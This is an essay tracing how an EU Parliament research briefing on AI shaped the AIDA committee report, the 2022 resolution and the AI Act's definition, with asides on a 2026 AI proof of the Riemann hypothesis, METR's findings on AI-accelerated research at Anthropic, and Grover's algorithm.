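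Boucher's problem now exists on a much larger scale in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers thin out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026 and released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the last. Novaknown reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the independent checks, said he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered, although nobody understood it. The organisations behind Lean and its main library also expressed "full confidence" in it, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

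So experts can be sure that every step is right and still be unable to say why the argument works. Not all AI proofs are like this. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable walkthrough of the invariant subspace result within days. Mathematicians can also rely on a proof checker while they look for an explanation. Nobody has an equivalent program for decisions about loans or medical treatment, where an explanation may be the only way to find a mistake.

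### From missing understanding to distant futures

In his conclusion, Boucher writes that AI's outward signs of understanding, creativity and empathy "fall short against rigorous criteria", and that today's AI is far from general intelligence. He never states the criteria. More importantly, a lack of understanding would not show that greater capability is far away. A model can prove a theorem whether or not it understands it, and legislators preparing for the consequences mainly need to know what AI can do.

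Boucher defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs intelligently across a wide range of contexts and problems. He defines superintelligence as AI with more general intelligence than typical humans, a lower threshold than that of many writers, who reserve the word for systems far beyond the best human minds. To reach the singularity, when AI begins to produce still more capable AI, the AI would also have to be autonomous.

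By 2026, language models met much of Boucher's definition of AGI. Claude models could write verse, answer questions in dozens of languages and prove theorems, though they still invented facts. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". This judgement covers only mathematics, so it does not establish superintelligence even by Boucher's standard, but it does make his "far from" look like a poor forecast.

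### The routes he expected

Boucher describes several ways AI might advance beyond the methods of 2019. DARPA's contextual AI would combine the power of neural networks with the clarity of written rules. Robots might build better computer hardware, which would run better AI, which would design better robots. Simulated evolution might produce intelligence if computers became powerful enough, particularly if engineers skipped the evolution of bodies, though he warns that the results might then be too alien for people to use. A copy of a human brain would have to simulate 86 billion neurons and about 150 trillion connections in real time. He also mentions "wetware", computing that uses biological material.

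Boucher is properly cautious about all of these, but he makes a serious mistake about quantum computers. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Forty qubits can be in a combination of about a trillion states. He concludes that a quantum computer looking for the one correct option in a trillion "can check them all at the same time, in a single operation". One operation can act on every state, but reading the result produces only one of them at random, so the chance of getting the correct one is still one in a trillion.

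Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, gradually raises the odds of reading the correct state. Each state has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of reading that state. With a trillion states, every amplitude starts at one millionth. Each step reverses the sign of the correct state's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This raises the correct state's amplitude, at first by about two millionths per step. Bringing it close to 1 takes (π/4) × √1,000,000,000,000 steps, or about 785,000. That is far fewer than the half a trillion checks an ordinary computer would need on average, but far more than a single operation. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better when there are no clues to the answer.

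The IBM machine that Boucher mentions stayed stable for 0.00009 seconds. To finish the search in that time, it would have needed to complete each step in about a ten-billionth of a second. A legislator who relied on his description would greatly overestimate what even a perfect quantum computer could do for AI.

His routes do not include general-purpose language models. He mentions predictive text, which he describes as linking each word to those that commonly follow it, but only as an everyday convenience. The systems that went furthest towards AGI came from developing word prediction with the neural networks of his second wave. His idea of contextual AI, which was supposed to combine networks with explicit rules, has partly come true. When Claude writes a proof in Lean, a network finds the argument and a program that follows strict rules checks it. This makes the result reliable but, as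 the Riemann proof shows, not necessarily understandable.

### The line between current and speculative AI

Boucher says that nobody knows how AI will develop and that several speculative futures deserve study so that people can prepare for them. But he objects to treating such futures as the same thing as the AI already in use. In the companion briefing, he calls his self-replicating robots a "speculated and unlikely future" and says the cancer tools are "already here".

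That division works well for robots and cancer tools, but it is harder to apply to what METR, an independent AI evaluator, found at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

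The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

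Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. She reports that the company was more cautious that week, saying in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

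None of this is the singularity as Boucher defined it, since the AI is still assisting human researchers. But it does not fit his account of existing AI either, because he treated AI that helps to produce better AI as speculative. By 2026 an outside team could quantify it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Boucher's advice to ask how mature a claim is is still useful, because the doubling is estimated from data while the compounding is assumed.

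The answer can change quickly, though. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis and said the company did not expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had their proof. They may have needed different techniques, so the statement was not necessarily wrong.

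## How the text reached a Parliament resolution

The Parliament's first documented use of the briefing was at a seminar on the ethics of AI on 19 March 2019. The seminar was part of the regular dialogue that the EU institutions must hold, under the treaties, with churches and with philosophical and non-confessional organisations. Officials filed the briefing with the seminar's papers, next to the companion briefing and a third from the same unit, *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (Kritikos, 2019), which covered the law. Kritikos thought the law was struggling to cope with opaque machines that learn by themselves.

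Antonio Tajani, the Parliament's president, hosted the seminar with Mairead McGuinness, the vice-president responsible for the dialogue. The speakers included Ephraim Mirvis, a chief rabbi from the United Kingdom; Paul Tighe, a bishop from the Vatican's culture council; Mike Flood of Humanists International; the philosopher Thomas Metzinger; and Suaad Onniselkä, a Finnish head teacher who develops courses in Islamic education. Eva Kaili, who chaired STOA, led one of the two panels. The programme does not list Boucher as a speaker.

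The Baha'i International Community's Brussels office also sent representatives, according to its *EU seeks guidance from religious and non-confessional organizations about ethical concerns*. JESC's *Artificial Intelligence and ethical concerns*, an account from a Jesuit centre in Brussels, covers arguments about lost factory jobs, election hacking, privacy and who pays when a robot causes harm, but does not mention the briefing. Participants could have read the briefing, but there is no evidence that any did.

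In early 2021, the European Parliamentary Research Service included the briefing in its *AI Repository* (2021), a five-page list of its work on AI. The briefing was one of 39 publications listed, eight of them from March 2019. One broken link in the list points to a folder with "STOA-AIDA" in its name, which is weak evidence that staff prepared the list for members of the Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA).

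### The study of 2020

The Parliament decided to set up the AIDA committee in June 2020. Niestadt (2022) explains that the committee's task was to investigate problems such as opaque decisions and discrimination, and to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy. Boucher's longer study came out the same month. *New STOA study on artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020) called the study timely and mentioned the new committee in the same paragraph.

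The study covers the same topics as both briefings. In chapter 4, Boucher then sets out more than 100 options for legislators, grouped under policy, technology and society. Many are alternatives to each other, such as writing laws specifically for AI or updating laws that apply to every technology. In "Language matters", the first of his five closing messages, he repeats a complaint from the opening of the briefing. He thinks the term "AI" has become an obstacle to useful debate because it covers so many different things.

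Chapter 2 reworks the briefing. It replaces backgammon with a new main example, a network that detects whether a picture shows a cat. This suits gradient descent much better because people can easily label a photograph "cat", whereas a backgammon position does not come with a correct answer. For evolutionary training, Boucher switches to chess and starts with 100 random players.

He also fills some of the gaps. He adds a box on supervised learning, which uses labelled data, and unsupervised learning, which looks for groups and associations without labels. He also adds a passage on reinforcement learning, which he compares to a child learning to walk. Another new example would help anyone who has to judge a company's test results. Engineers trained a program to tell dogs from wolves, and it did well on their pictures, but it did so by checking for snow in the background.

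Some of the corrections are incomplete. In the briefing, Boucher wrote, "It has been suggested that three hidden layers are enough" for any problem. In 2020 he wrote more cautiously that three layers "may be enough", but he also wrote "in theory", which makes the claim sound better established than a suggestion. He now correctly describes a truth value in fuzzy logic as how well a patient fits the category of having a fever, but in his summary he calls it a level of confidence, which again confuses degree with probability.

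Boucher's explanation of gradient descent changed little in 2020, and most of the changes made it worse. In 2019 he mentioned the backward error signal, but in 2020 he writes only that the algorithms work "by adjusting the ANN and checking whether the error has reduced" (ANN stands for artificial neural network) and that calculus would explain the process best. He adds a helpful footnote saying that a real error landscape would have millions of dimensions. He still uses "learning rate" for two different settings, and the hiker in his analogy who chooses a fast one now "runs blindly through the fog". He also kept his mistake about quantum computers and his view that data was the key factor in recent progress.

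The additions on future AI matter most for what happened next. Boucher now describes the singularity as AI "breaking free from human control", a phrase that is not in the briefing. In a new section he argues that AGI would need at least one "paradigm shift", a fundamental change of approach. A footnote gives some reason to doubt his caution. In a 2014 survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075. Boucher notes a suggestion that Bostrom is too optimistic about the pace of AI. But he also notes that Bostrom had thought a program might beat the world champion at Go within a decade, and that one did within three years.

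### The same phrases in three texts

Axel Voss, a German member from the centre-right European People's Party, was AIDA's rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report. His *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* is dated 2 November 2021. The committee's final version, *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, followed in April 2022. Both include a short explanation of AI, in paragraphs 9 to 14 of the draft and 12 to 17 of the final report, and much of the wording is Boucher's.

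| Subject | Boucher, 2020 study | European Parliament, 2021 draft | European Parliament, 2022 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term "AI" | "an umbrella term" for technologies with "little more in common than their apparent intelligence" | "an umbrella term" for technologies with "little more in common than" human-defined objectives and some autonomy | "an umbrella term", with a longer definition added |
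| Symbolic AI | "the main approach to AI applications from the 1950s to the 1990s" | "the main approach to AI from the 1950s to the 1990s" | Same as the draft |
| "Narrow" AI | "domain-specific niches such as chess or cat recognition" | "domain-specific niches such as chess or facial recognition" | "domain-specific niches such as chess or image recognition" |
| Speculative AI | "breaking free from human control" | machines that "could even break free from human control" | machines "outperforming human intelligence in many areas" |

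The closest match is in the description of the first wave. Boucher defines symbolic AI as "encoding the knowledge and experience of experts into sets of rules" for a machine to execute. Voss uses the same phrase but with "a set of rules", and the committee kept it. With so many matches in nearly the same order, whoever wrote the draft almost certainly worked from the study.

They also show that the writer used the study, not the briefing. The 2019 text lacks the dates for symbolic AI, the "domain-specific niches" and the escape from human control. Of the phrases in the table, it contains only "umbrella term". The lists of sources at the front of both AIDA texts support this, since they include the 2020 study but not the briefing. They also include Reillon's 2018 introduction, which Boucher's briefing might have replaced, and a June 2021 EPRS paper called *What if we chose new metaphors for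 artificial intelligence?*, whose subject is close to Boucher's message about language.

The lists alone would prove little, because they contain dozens of laws, studies and working papers that members need not have read. Footnotes would be better evidence. Voss put a fuller version of the European Parliament draft, dated 9 November, on his own website. It has footnotes, but none in the paragraphs that explain AI. Later in the draft, Voss warns that pilots' reliance on automation has contributed to air crashes. Boucher had also written about this subject, but Voss's footnote cites a different EPRS study, on the ethics of AI.

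Voss also uses the wave scheme, describing a first wave of expert rules and a second of learning from data. If Boucher took the scheme from DARPA, as seems likely, then a grouping that an American military agency used to present its own research had reached a committee of the European Parliament. Voss leaves out DARPA's third wave, the one the agency was funding, and mentions only "speculative concepts that may or may not exist in the future". One page earlier, he calls the current industrial revolution a "fourth wave", which may confuse readers.

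### What the politicians changed

Boucher separated current from speculative AI so that legislators could prepare for speculative developments without neglecting the AI already in use. Voss used the same distinction to argue that there was little to worry about. He wrote that many fears rest on hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence, and that there are "significant doubts" that anyone can build such things. He described most AI in use as "almost or even completely risk-free" and said that only "a very small number" of uses need regulation. He concluded that the public debate should concentrate on AI's "enormous potential".

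This does not follow, because even if superintelligence were impossible, a system that sorts job applications could still discriminate against women. Voss's examples of harmless AI were automatic translation, gaming machines and factory robots, from which legislators can learn nothing about policing or credit. Boucher had written in the study of an "urgent need" to respond to the effects AI already has, but Voss left that half of Boucher's argument out of these paragraphs.

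On 9 November 2021, Table.Media's *AIDA report on AI* predicted that some of the draft's recommendations would cause disputes. Three months later, according to Agence Europe, the committee had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, which contains the explanation of AI.

The members changed the argument more than the explanation. They removed "significant" from the doubts about speculative AI and added that legislators must deal with present risks, because AI deployed without safeguards had demonstrably caused racial and sex discrimination. They replaced the claim that the "vast majority" of systems were almost risk-free with the claim that a "majority" are "low-risk". They still wanted a public debate about AI's potential, but based on European values and on principles such as transparency and fairness. On this point the final report is closer to Boucher's reasoning than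 the draft was, though it keeps less of his wording.

The committee also improved on Boucher's briefing by making it clearer why chips matter. He had credited the growth of machine learning to data, but the committee wrote that AI had overtaken symbolic methods "thanks to the significant increases in computing capacities". It added computing power to the draft's opening account of what drives the digital revolution.

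Other changes made the explanation worse. Under the new definition, AI is based on software that uses "probabilistic models and algorithmic prediction". Expert systems generally use neither, yet the next paragraph describes them as the main approach to AI for forty years. Voss had written, following Boucher, that AI "does not understand the actions it performs". The committee wrote instead that AI's programming "is not designed to fully recognise the actions that the AI system performs", which is harder to understand and impossible to test.

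Neither text kept Boucher's uncertainty about the future. He thought AGI was beyond current technology, but he reported the experts' estimates and wanted people to examine several possible paths to it. Voss questioned whether anyone could achieve speculative AI "with our technologies and scientific laws", and the committee left those words in. It was reasonable in 2021 to doubt that the technology was sufficient, but there was much less reason to doubt that scientific laws allow general intelligence, since human brains obey the same laws. A legislator who relied on that paragraph would have had less reason to prepare for more capable AI than one who had read the study.

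### The vote

The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022. The Parliament's official summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, gives the result as 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. A resolution of this kind tells the Commission, which proposes EU legislation, and the national governments what the Parliament wants, but it is not law and they may ignore it.

The summary shows that the adopted resolution kept the softer line on risk. Voss was convinced that "it is not AI as a technology that should be regulated", only its risky uses, and that companies should regulate low-risk AI themselves. The Parliament decided that it is "not always" the technology that needs regulating, and that even low-risk systems may have to meet transparency requirements. Members also called for campaigns to help citizens understand AI's opportunities and risks, a task similar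 to the one Boucher had taken on for members.

With the vote, sentences that Boucher had written as an official to help members think became, with some editing, part of a text in the Parliament's name. The 495 members who voted for it did not necessarily endorse his account of machine learning. The explanation took up about a page of a very long text, and most of these members were presumably thinking about competition with China and the United States, investment or fundamental rights.

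### The definition in the AI Act

The distinction between written rules and learning gained legal force in 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI-related activities* cites AIDA as an example of how the Parliament took a leading part in regulating AI. But the Commission had proposed the Act a year before the resolution, and other committees negotiated it.

Under Article 3 of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may also adapt once in use. The important word is "infers". According to recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

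The Act's boundary falls within Boucher's first wave, although it resembles his division between the first and second. His tax calculator would probably fall outside the Act, because people write every rule and the computer only applies them. But the same recital counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI if they draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. The law could therefore treat Boucher's rule-based doctor as an AI system but not his tax calculator, although he used both to illustrate the same method.

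Similarly, the Commission's guidelines exclude a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula somebody wrote. A network that had learned to play chess, like the ones in Boucher's study, would normally count.

The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, and no document connects this definition to Boucher. In his draft, Voss had already urged legislators to align with the OECD. His phrase about "human-defined objectives", which replaced Boucher's "apparent intelligence", came from the OECD's 2019 recommendation. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may still have to decide how much inference a rule-based system needs to count as AI.
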